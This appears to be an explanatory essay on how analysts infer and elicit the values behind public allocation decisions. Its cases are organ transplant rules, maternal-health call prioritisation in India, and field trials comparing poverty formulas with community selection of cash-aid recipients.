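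In the best-known result, proximity accounted for 81% of the formula's total weight. Many people in the transplant field were shocked, according to UNOS, the organisation that ran the system. However, Alcorn notes that the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, perhaps too far for a transplant. With the same formula and a maximum distance of 1,000 miles, the share falls to 48%. The exchange rate is a better guide to the old rules because it does not depend on the most distant patient in the data.

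This analysis found weights on patients' characteristics but, unlike the PROGRESA study, did not separately estimate how much each patient would gain, so it cannot show whether the rules favoured some patients more than their expected benefit would justify.

### Rewriting past phone calls in India

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can telephone only a few of them each week. An optimisation system chooses whom to call. It uses estimates of how likely each mother is to start or stop listening, with and without a call, to calculate how large a bonus would make skipping her as good as calling her. Staff call the mothers with the highest figures. The original system's objective counted each mother as 1 in a week when she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

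Staff told researchers that the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) tried to find a better objective with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates an objective from examples of decisions. Nobody could write out ideal decisions for thousands of mothers, so in their design the manager of the calling service looks at summaries of past calls and gives a general instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk mothers to high-risk ones. A program edits the past record accordingly, choosing at random which mothers in each group lose or gain a call. The learning algorithm then finds the rewards that best explain the edited record, which reflects the calls the manager would have preferred rather than the calls health workers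 made.

Jain and colleagues tested this on ten weeks of records from 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, followed by simulations of the next ten weeks. The learned rewards moved calls towards high-risk mothers, meaning those with at least two of three disadvantages: low income, little education and no phone of their own. The researchers also wrote a new objective by hand, which gave credit for keeping high-risk mothers listening and removed any reason to call low-risk ones. That formula left 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under the learned rewards. It had no term for spreading calls among mothers, while the edited records contained many examples of this.

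The effect on listening was usually small. In one test with a limit on how many calls could move, high-risk mothers received 18% more calls but listened only 0.3% more. When the instruction was to favour those who responded most to a call, mothers listened 11% more but received 260% more calls. The learned rewards are also hard to read as values. Each mother has her own reward, and because the edits are partly random, two similar mothers can end up with different ones.

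Jain and colleagues said that more work was needed before deployment. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe the system that ARMMAN used from April 2022. It served more than 350,000 mothers and used the original 1-or-0 objective. In a randomised trial, one version of the system reduced the decline in listening by 31% compared with making no calls, but the trial did not test learned rewards. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes experiments on ARMMAN data that use no edited records. Instead, a language model takes a priority stated in words, such as favouring young and low-income mothers, and writes the reward formula.

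### Whose values are they?

All three projects started from decisions by officials or staff, and those decisions can have causes other than values. In the hill and valley example, officials who valued every household equally but underestimated what 20 of the hill households would gain would have served the same people. They would also have served the same people if a washed-out bridge had kept staff from reaching those 20 households. An analyst who knew the true gains but did not know about the mistake or the bridge would conclude that officials cared less about the hills.

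Officials built PROGRESA's poverty score to identify poor households and began using it before the experiment had measured anyone's gains, so a low weight on indigenous households could hardly have been a deliberate discount for their larger gains. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dislike the implied weights can change the policy. Stewart and colleagues caution that their weights may not match the judgements that the people who wrote the lung rules intended.

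The weights can also reflect political motives. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared California's planned high-speed rail network with alternative designs and inferred that its planners placed a high value on political support. That support partly reflects the public's wishes, since voters were more likely to back the project if it promised economic gains where they lived. But a planner seeking votes has less reason to consider people who cannot vote or whose support is already certain.

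None of these records includes the preferences of the people affected. Poor families in Mexico did not choose the poverty score, and the mothers in Mumbai supplied data on their listening but did not say who should be called. An agency that used inferred weights as its new objective would repeat its old priorities and mistakes.

The weights are more useful for auditing a programme, because people can compare them with what officials say they want. In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents, whose answers gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others. The 1999 ranking implied about 16% less weight. Residents also valued children's health more than the ranking implied. They were not necessarily recipients, and they answered more than two decades later, but the public can still compare their answers with the official score. An audit can also track how the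 weights change. When the government revised the score in 2003 to give older and smaller households more priority, the implied weight on indigenous households rose to about 6% above that on others, while the extra weight for a household with half the income fell from about 14% to 5%.

In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), Björkegren and colleagues suggest that civil society groups could run such audits without officials' permission and bring the results to a public hearing. The groups would still need the allocation data and credible estimates of who gains. A randomised pilot is the easiest source of those estimates, so critics may have little evidence to use if the agency has not run one.

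The lung analysis shows how inferred weights can start a debate. The committee redesigning the rules used the weights as a baseline for comparison with answers from later pairwise comparison exercises. It also kept the formula as a possible backup in case the transplant community could not agree on anything more ambitious. The committee wanted to consider a patient's height and immune sensitivity, which both affect the chance of finding a suitable donor, but the old rules had ignored these factors, so it could not infer weights for them from past rankings. A composite score replaced the old classes on March 9, 2023, according to the OPTN (2024), the national transplant network.

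## Experiments: do preference questions recover what people value?

When officials cannot infer a weight from past decisions, they have to ask people. Experiments show how many questions this takes and how closely the resulting weights match what respondents value.

### How each answer narrows the weights

A few questions can reveal a lot about what someone values if a computer chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Suppose Dana cares about two goals of a transplant system, survival on the waiting list and years of life gained from transplants, and analysts score each from 0 to 100. Her weight on survival is w and her weight on life-years is 1 − w. Before she answers any questions, w could be anything from 0 to 1.

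The first question offers Dana 10 extra points of survival or 10 extra points of life-years, which are equally good if w is 0.5. She chooses survival, so the computer discards every weight below 0.5. Next it offers 10 points of survival or 30 points of life-years, which are equally good when 10w = 30(1 − w), or w = 0.75. She chooses life-years, so the computer discards every weight above 0.75. Two answers have removed three quarters of the possible range, and three more well-chosen questions would narrow it to a width of about 0.03. A badly chosen question, such as 10 points of survival or 5 of life-years, would remove nothing, because anyone with a weight above a third would choose survival and all the remaining weights are above that.

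The possible weights on three goals form a triangle, and each answer to a preference question cuts it along a straight line. For six goals, the weights form a five-dimensional shape that is hard to cut exactly in half. The algorithm that Zilberstein and colleagues built for their heart transplant study finds a point near the centre of the remaining weights. It then constructs two options that a person with those weights would value equally, and that differ in the direction where the weights are least certain, so that either answer rules out a large part of what remains.

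Cutting can permanently remove the true weight if an answer is wrong. If Dana's true weight were 0.4 and she misread the first question, no later answer could bring the estimate below 0.5. The algorithm therefore keeps any weights that contradict an answer by only a small margin. This protects against mistakes on close choices, but not against large errors.

### How many questions are enough

Any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to d × log(1/ε) to find the weights on d goals to within an error of ε. The number of weight lists it has to tell apart grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d − 1). Each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or too close to call), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different combinations of answers. For six goals and an error of 0.05, there are about 3.2 million lists to tell apart, which takes at least 14 questions, ignoring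 constant factors.

Cutting can stall when the target is precise, so it is not guaranteed to finish in a set number of questions. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore switch after 30 questions to a second method, sieving. The computer starts with millions of hypothetical outcomes, arranged so that a person's favourite reveals her weights. She compares pairs from a random sample until the computer can rank the whole sample. It then discards every outcome that the ranking proves to be no better than her favourite so far, and repeats with a new sample. The average number of questions is at most proportional to d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)), which is above the minimum but grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

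In simulations with six goals, choosing questions at random failed to reach the target within 250 questions. Cutting alone needed up to about 50 questions, and the combined method needed fewer. A rival algorithm needed about as many questions as the combined method, but the combined method had 30% less error when the simulated answers contained mistakes.

All these figures assume that a weighted sum describes what people want. If analysts assume only that utility is *monotone*, meaning that an improvement on any goal never makes a person worse off, then one person might be satisfied only when certain combinations of goals do well together, and another only by different combinations. With 20 goals there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, and analysts who learn that one combination satisfies somebody learn nothing about the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best outcome for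 just two such people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of goals. With six goals, their proof involves only 20 combinations, so the result is a stronger argument for weighted sums when there are many goals.

### A test on heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues tried their algorithm on members of academic communities. Each question compared two hypothetical results of a national policy on six goals. In one example, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more life-years per donor heart, but 95 fewer transplants a year within the first year of waiting and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged areas. Twenty-six people finished, answering between 17 and 74 questions each (39.8 on average). Another 22 gave up, typically after about eight questions.

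Everyone then answered ten more randomly chosen questions, which the algorithm had not used. The estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% after the researchers set aside answers of "too close to call". Agreement rose to 91.2% when they allowed the model to be wrong by up to 0.1 on its utility scale. This allowance is generous because, for a person with the average weights, the second option in the example above is better by only about 0.08, so the model would be counted as correct whichever option the person chose.

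Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers tested whether language models could use these explanations to predict better. The weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time for these participants. Three language models scored between 65% and 73% when given the earlier answers and explanations, and between 72% and 79% when also given the weighted sum's prediction. The best model got only four fewer answers right than the weighted sum, out of 130. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a small Mistral model, so a stronger model might close the gap.

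A weighted sum will not suit every question. If people valued a public budget as a weighted sum of spending shares, their ideal budget would spend everything on one department. Theorists usually assume instead that people judge a budget by its distance from their ideal, but differ on how to measure that distance. For example, someone whose ideal split between three departments is 50–30–20 percent might have to choose between 41–30–29, 43–40–17 and 43–26–31. The first is best if she adds up the gaps between each share and its ideal, the second if she adds up the squares of those gaps, and the third if she looks only at the department that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share.

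For *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) ran 82 polls in Israel and found that none of five standard formulas consistently predicted most people's choices. People often weighed a cut to a department's budget differently from an increase of the same size. But almost 90% of respondents followed a looser pattern, preferring a budget more as it moved in a straight line towards their ideal. People can therefore have orderly preferences that a standard formula misses. The researchers analysed only the 52% of responses that passed their attention checks.

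Zilberstein and colleagues then turned the heart transplant answers into a policy. They averaged the participants' weights, and a program with perfect foresight computed the best allocation of donor hearts from January to March 2019. A neural network learned to imitate its choices using only the information available when each heart arrived. The researchers ran the network in a simulation of April to December 2019 and compared it with the current rules and with a simple policy that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years.

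| | Mean weight | Current rules | Most life-years | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients receiving a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
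| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the perfect-foresight score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.95** | 1.00 |

The optimised policy beat the current rules on every goal except distance, but most of the improvement depended little on the elicitation. Under the mean weights, life-years account for about nine tenths of the gain over the current rules, and the simple policy already achieves 0.92 without any survey. Participants' other priorities mainly raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas, from 60.8% to 66.2%.

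The ratios also depend on where each scale starts. The survival scale starts at 50%, so every policy earns about 0.21 for a rate near 87%. If the scale started at 87.3%, with each percentage point worth as much as before, the current rules would fall from 0.66 to about 0.39 and the optimised policy from 0.95 to about 0.90. The policies would rank in the same order, but the current rules would look much worse.

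The simulation uses statistical estimates of life-years both to choose patients and to score the results, so the winning choices will tend to be ones whose benefits are overestimated, as with the overrated timetables. It also replays past arrivals of donors and patients, so it cannot show how hospitals would respond to new rules.

The sample is a more serious limit. Fourteen of the 26 participants had doctorates, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The researchers recorded age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether anyone had needed a transplant or worked in the field. Participants also differed widely in their preferences. The weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared about these patients a great deal and most hardly at all. The study demonstrates that the method can work from start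 to finish, but its weights are not a sufficient basis for American heart transplant policy.

### Judging results or judging patients

Zilberstein and colleagues ask about results because they think questions about individual patients confuse means with ends. Someone who would give a heart to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old may believe that the younger patient will live longer with it, or that young people deserve a chance at a full life. If her reason is longevity, a policy that estimates life-years directly will serve her better than one that favours young patients.

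The argument is plausible, but the study does not test it, because no participant answered questions about patients. The argument also applies only to values that show up in totals. A person who thinks that a criminal record should never affect who gets an organ cares about how the system chooses, which a table of results does not show.

Earlier experiments did ask about patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. It described eight patients, and 289 respondents compared all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers estimated a score for each patient with the Bradley–Terry model, in which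 the difference between the scores of patients A and B is the logarithm of the odds that a respondent chooses A over B. If A's score is higher by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The researchers then used the scores to break ties in an exchange algorithm.

Respondents generally gave age more weight than drinking. They preferred a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker in the same health, but they could prefer the older patient if the younger one also had a history of cancer. Asking about every pair was possible only because there were so few features. Ten features with two values each would give 1,024 patient profiles and more than half a million pairs.

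Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put these and similar questions to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. Many of the models put drinking ahead of age, and some never traded one feature against another. On a set of 14 questions, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. An agency that used such a model in place of a survey would have greatly overestimated how much people agreed.

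Training one open model on 3,960 answers from 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting the same people's other answers from 58% to 77%. However, a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the trained language models learned to choose the coin flip too, but mostly on questions where the people had not.

Errors like these may come from the form of the model as well as from a lack of data. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. They warn that a model whose form does not match how people make moral decisions can be inaccurate and lose their trust.

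### Recommending a policy without learning every weight

An agency choosing one policy may not need precise weights. Suppose Dana's weight on survival lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Policy X scores 60 on both survival and life-years, so it is worth 60 to her whatever her weight. Policy Y scores 80 on survival and 30 on life-years, so it is worth between 55 and 67.5. A cautious adviser would recommend X because its worst case is better. But Y is better if her weight is above 0.6, so one question that reveals whether her weight is above or below 0.6 is enough to choose between them.

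Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested an algorithm that works this way. At each step, it chooses the question that most improves the worst case of the policy it will recommend. The researchers recruited 193 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They had simulated 25 policies with British data from spring and summer 2020, and the algorithm described each by 16 measures, including life-years saved and the chances of survival in six age groups.

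Each participant answered ten questions from the algorithm and ten random ones, and the order of the two sets varied between participants. A final question asked them to choose between the policies the two sets had produced. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues report this as a 21% advantage, which is the 33-person difference divided by 155. The other 38 participants were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy.

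This is a more direct test than predicting a few extra answers, because people judged the recommendation itself. It shows that ten well-chosen questions are better than ten random ones, but not that the recommended policy was anyone's favourite among the 25. About half of the participants said they worked in healthcare, and the others had to imagine that they did.

### The same question on another day

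The methods so far assume that a person who answers a question today would give the same answer next week, apart from occasional slips. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The main study analysed 52 people. Three of its repeated questions had an obvious answer and three were controversial. In one controversial question, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant.

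People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the obvious questions, but 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. In a smaller study of 19 people, the figures for controversial questions were 90% to 95%. Answers are less steady than these rates suggest. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time and each occasion is independent, she will answer the same question differently in two surveys about 24% of the time.

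Close calls seem to explain the variation in people's answers better than haste does. Answers varied most when a person's own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, and people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

To test how this affects learned weights, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million pairs of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement arises because each session had only 60 questions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on 89% of pairs. By that standard, limited data explains slightly more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions, and changes in how the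 person answers explain the rest.

This complicates adaptive elicitation, which deliberately asks about near-ties because those questions are the most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) accordingly concludes that the value of adaptive questions depends on how much people's answers vary and on the model's assumptions.

The heart transplant study has the same difficulty. Its algorithm guarantees an error of at most 0.05 only if people answer without mistakes. When Zilberstein and colleagues simulated random errors of up to 0.1 in the comparisons, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35. They did not ask anyone the same question twice, so nobody can tell how many of the model's wrong predictions come from people changing their answers and how many from a poor formula.

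Averaging over many people cancels out some of the variation if it is random, but helps less when opinion is evenly divided. In the example of the two kidney patients, 53% of all answers favoured the first, and Boerstler and colleagues caution against treating such a narrow lead as a settled public preference. They recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high. Some respondents may be indifferent between two patients and choose either one, even though the result matters to the patients.

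### Predicting answers that nobody gave

In large online consultations, most possible votes are never cast. One consultation on the future of Europe had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals. Participants cast 892,273 votes, less than 0.4% of the number there would have been if everyone had voted on every proposal. Some platforms fill in the missing votes with predictions. Polis, which Taiwan used when working out rules for Uber, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before it sorts participants into opinion groups.

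Developers usually judge such predictions by how many hidden votes they get right. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, argue that this is not enough, because errors can be harmless or harmful depending on where they fall. Suppose a model predicts ten hidden votes on each of four proposals and gets 30 of the 40 right. If four of its ten errors turn supporters of one proposal into opponents, predicted support for that proposal among the ten voters can be 40% when real support is 80%. If two of those four errors went in each direction, predicted support would match the real 80%, and the model's overall accuracy would still be 75%.

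They propose three further measures. The first is the share of proposals whose approval rate, after the model fills in the missing votes, stays within the 95% margin of error around the rate among actual votes. The second is the model's largest distortion of any group's approval rate on each proposal, averaged across proposals, where a group might be an age group or political camp. The third is how closely the groups of people who vote alike match before and after the predictions are added, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

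Lequeu and colleagues tested a range of prediction methods on 14 consultations. Accuracy explained only 5% to 14% of the variation in the three new measures, and the most accurate method ranked fifth or sixth on each. No method kept 95% of approval rates within the margin of error in any consultation. Even the best method on the group measure distorted the worst-affected group's approval by about 22 percentage points on average, and the best score for keeping groups together was 0.23.

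The new measures also have flaws. The margin of error depends on the assumption that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who did not, but participants may skip proposals for a reason. If they do, a correct prediction could fall outside the margin. The group measure can also exaggerate distortion when there are few hidden votes, since with five votes a single error shifts a group's approval by 20 percentage points. Still, missing data probably does not fully explain the poor results. When the researchers gave the models more votes from each participant, accuracy improved and group distortion fell, but the share of plausible approval rates hardly changed.

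## Randomised field trials: a poverty formula against the community's own choice

Preference questions in experiments are usually hypothetical, but in trials in Indonesia and Niger, villagers decided which of their neighbours would receive cash. In other villages, a statistical formula determined who received it. Villages were randomly assigned to one method or the other, so researchers could measure what changed when residents' judgement replaced an official objective.

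### How the formula ranks households

Governments of poor countries often cannot check incomes, because most people work informally and have no payslips. Many use a *proxy means test* instead. Analysts take a survey that measured households' consumption in detail and fit a regression to find the weights on visible characteristics, such as wall material or motorcycle ownership, that best predict consumption. Government staff then record the same characteristics door to door, the formula predicts each household's consumption, and the households with the lowest predictions get aid. PROGRESA's poverty score was a formula of this general kind. As in other prediction systems, officials' values affect the result mainly through the choice of what to predict, which here is consumption.

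In an invented village, predicted monthly consumption per person is

$40 + $15 for a motorcycle + $10 for brick walls − $4 for each child

There are two payments, meant for households that consume less than $40 per person.

| Household | Characteristics | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Bamboo walls, two children | **$32** | $45 |
| Budi | Brick walls, three children | **$38** | $35 |
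| Citra | Brick walls, motorcycle, one child; the main earner has just fallen ill | $61 | $30 |
| Dewi | Brick walls; a widow with no other earner | $50 | $44 |

The formula selects Adi and Budi. Selecting Adi is an *inclusion error*, since his household is above the line, and leaving out Citra is an *exclusion error*. Neighbours who knew about the illness might choose Budi and Citra, which would be right by the government's standard. They might also choose Citra and Dewi, because a widow without an earner has little to fall back on. An evaluator who measured consumption would count Dewi as an error, even if the neighbours knew how much she consumed. A high error rate under community choice can therefore mean that villagers are badly informed, that they favour their friends, or that they disagree with the government about who is poor.

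### The trial in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tried to separate these explanations. Working with the Indonesian government, they selected one neighbourhood, averaging 54 households, in each of 640 villages. They assigned 209 villages to the formula, 214 to ranking by the community and 217 to a mix of the two. Each selected household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. They fixed the number of payments in advance, at about 30% of households.

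The formula used 49 indicators, weighted separately for each district, and explained 48% of the variation in consumption in the data used to build it. In the community villages, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall and drew cards with households' names in random order. Residents said as a group which of two households was better off, and the facilitator placed each card along the string accordingly. These pairwise comparisons decided who got money. In the mixed villages, residents first ranked every household. Government staff then surveyed the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and used the formula to choose the recipients from among them.

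Before the selection began, a survey company measured the consumption of about 5,750 households and asked a sample of residents in each neighbourhood to rank one another privately. The last three rows of the table show how closely each method's ranking matched other rankings of the same people, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated.

| | Formula | Community | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded, by consumption | 30% | 33% | 33% |
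| Complaints in the village comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Match with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Match with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Match with people's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula was slightly better at finding households with low consumption, though the three-point gap is only marginally significant. Most of the extra errors under community choice involved households close to the poverty line, and residents identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did. In a simulation of a monthly payment of about $10, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and community ranking cut it to 32.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

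The difference in complaints was much larger. Villages were assigned their method at random, so it cannot be explained by differences between villages, such as how much they like to hold meetings. Comparisons of existing programmes cannot rule out such differences because, as Alatas and colleagues point out, governments often use community selection where the state is weak, and a formula would probably have done badly there too.

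Combining the two methods was no more accurate than community ranking and cost more than using either alone. Residents surveyed afterwards were no more satisfied with the combination than with the formula. This result is discouraging for agencies that consult the public and then let a formula decide.

The private rankings are the best evidence that residents defined poverty differently. They predicted consumption even after controlling for every indicator in the formula, so neighbours knew things that the formula missed. But residents also consistently considered more than consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked those headed by widows about ten percentiles lower. They ranked large households as better off, perhaps because people who live together share costs. They also ranked relatives of local leaders as better off, perhaps because those households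 may be able to get help in a crisis. Residents ranked households that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, so they do not seem to have punished that spending.

Random assignment shows that the meetings moved the lists towards residents' own view of who was poor, but not why residents held that view, because the trial did not randomise household characteristics such as widowhood. A poorly educated household head, for instance, might rank low because neighbours worry about his earning power, or because education is easier to observe than consumption. Tiredness may also have added some errors. In the community villages, the last household considered was about 6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, though this estimate is imprecise.

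### Did local elites capture the choice?

A common objection to community choice is that powerful residents will steer the money to themselves and their relatives. The Indonesian trial tested this. In a random half of the community and mixed villages, facilitators invited everyone to the meeting. In the other half, the neighbourhood head invited at most seven people, typically local leaders such as teachers and religious figures. Attendance was 48% of households at the open meetings and 18% at the invitation-only ones, but the error rate hardly differed. Leaders' households and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under community ranking than under the formula. With invitation-only meetings, the gap was about 3 points and not distinguishable from zero.

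Leaders may not have thought three dollars worth stealing, however. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, from 2010 and 2011, in which a typical recipient stood to gain almost $1,000 over six years. The government used the formula in 200 villages and community meetings in 100. The households that communities chose consumed about 10% more than those the formula chose, compared with 6% more in the first trial. But their neighbours had also privately ranked them as poorer, which would be surprising if leaders had diverted the money. Leaders-only and open meetings again gave similar results. Residents were more satisfied with community choice, although they wanted just as many changes to the final list as under the formula.

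This trial was a weaker test of community choice than the first. The formula produced a starting list that filled about three quarters of the places, and residents then added and removed names. They also selected a much smaller group, roughly the poorest 6% of households.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Indonesian village governments used local committees and public meetings to choose more than 8 million households for payments of about $150 each. The scheme was national, so there was no randomised comparison this time. Sumarto and colleagues instead used fresh survey data to simulate a formula, and found that the households the villages chose consumed about 13% more than those the formula would have picked. A real formula would have had to use older records, so the true gap was probably smaller. Villages again gave extra priority to widows, and also to households with a recent illness.

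Indonesians are still arguing about who gets aid. In September 2025, the country's media reported that 45% of social assistance recipients may have been mistargeted, and officials began checking 12 million of them, according to *Who gets help and why* (McCarthy, 2026). In the first trial's formula villages, roughly four in ten recipients were above the consumption line. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but a formula can produce errors on this scale without any corruption.

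### The trial in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar comparison inside a national programme that paid about $20 a month for two years. They assigned each of 318 villages to one of three methods: a proxy means test, a second formula that predicted food insecurity, or community selection. For community selection, each village formed three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of other residents. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the three rankings.

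As in Indonesia, the proxy means test was better at finding households with low consumption. Of the households it selected, 93% were below the national poverty line, against 85% of those the committees selected. By this measure the committees did no better than a lottery would have, because 85% of the households they passed over were also poor. But the households they selected had fewer possessions, less livestock and less stored food than those they left out, so they were not choosing at random. On most measures other than consumption, including food security and child malnutrition, the three methods selected similar people.

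The results on legitimacy were very different from Indonesia's. Average satisfaction hardly varied between methods, and 83% of respondents wanted their village's method used again. Among people who received nothing, those in villages with the proxy means test were 7% more likely than those in committee villages to want the same method again, and those in villages with the food formula were 11% more likely. Yet they reported more undeserving recipients under the proxy means test than under the committees.

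After accounting for how poor each household was, Premand and Schnitzer also found that committee members' own households had a 14-point advantage in the leaders' rankings and a 20-point advantage in the mixed committee's. The women's committee showed no significant bias. Averaging the three rankings cut the advantage to about 8 points, and members' relatives gained nothing. Single committees also wrongly left out households that few people in the village knew, and averaging corrected this too. The objection about elites is therefore partly right in Niger, but the more precise worry is that any committee's members will favour their own households, and adding a second and third committee largely contains this bias.

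48% of villagers said that committee members might try to benefit themselves, which could explain why people who missed out preferred a formula. Poverty was also so widespread that any method had to exclude many poor households, and exclusion by a questionnaire may be easier to accept than exclusion by fifteen neighbours. The small size of the committees is a less convincing explanation, because in Indonesia satisfaction was as high after leaders-only meetings as after open ones. Indonesia had also seen protests over earlier aid lists, which may have made residents there unusually suspicious of official selection. Random assignment within each country cannot show which of these differences mattered, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

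Public approval was a poor guide to what people thought. When the programme asked villagers to validate its lists, they approved over 99% of the selected households under every method. But in the later household survey, 56% of respondents said the lists had left out at least one poor household.

### Machine learning and phone records

The formulas in both trials were ordinary regressions. Newer systems use machine learning, and some replace the household survey with phone records. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches with community choice in southern Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly paid 22,000 households about $300 each. They applied every method to the same 5,006 surveyed households, rather than randomising villages to different methods, and checked which ones identified the 21% with the lowest consumption.

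The proxy means test used machine learning to select and weight 45 household characteristics. The phone method combined many decision trees to predict consumption from 1,578 measures of phone use, such as how often people called, bought credit or moved between phone masts. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents in each neighbourhood met to identify the poorest fifth.

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Cost of each extra household screened | Welfare gain |
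|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | **52%** | $1.25 | **58.5%** |
| Phone records | 32% | about zero | 45.1% |
| Community meeting | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | not given | 32.6% |

The last column shows the estimated benefit of a $5 million programme under each method, as a percentage of what it would achieve if officials knew everyone's consumption at no cost. Money that reaches poorer people counts for more in the estimate.

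Community meetings did only slightly better than a lottery. Residents had been asked to find people with the lowest socio-economic status, not the lowest consumption, and as in Indonesia they gave extra priority to widows and widowers. This different idea of poverty does not fully explain the result. When Aiken and colleagues used people's own ratings of their wealth as the standard, the proxy means test still did better than the meetings, and the phone method did about as well. The meetings may also have been at a disadvantage because they took place in November 2023, eight months after the survey that measured consumption. Choosing a neighbour who had become poor since the survey, for example by losing work, would have counted as an error.

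Phone records have an advantage when a programme must screen many people with little money. In Togo, a GiveDirectly programme with a similar budget screened about twice as many households. The estimated welfare gain there was 68.1% with phone records and 65.7% with a proxy means test. Higher survey costs in Togo contributed to this result. The data also left out households without a matching phone number, which makes the phone method look better than it would be in practice. The study did not compare either method with community choice.

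A model trained to predict consumption from phone data has the same objective as a proxy means test. It can reduce the cost of screening and perhaps detect a fall in income sooner, but if residents think a widow should come first, predicting consumption more accurately will not give her priority.

### A formula with residents' weights

Residents' priorities can go into the formula itself. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, propose holding ranking meetings in a sample of villages and using the results to set the formula's weights for all the other villages. Their method estimates the weights most likely to have produced the residents' rankings, as the PROGRESA study did with officials' rankings.

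In the invented village, suppose the rankings elsewhere show that widowhood lowers a household's position as much as a motorcycle raises it. Dewi's score falls by 15, from 50 to 35, and she replaces Budi as the second recipient. This happens without anyone in her village having to discuss her circumstances in public, which is a benefit because many people are ashamed to be identified as poor in front of their neighbours.

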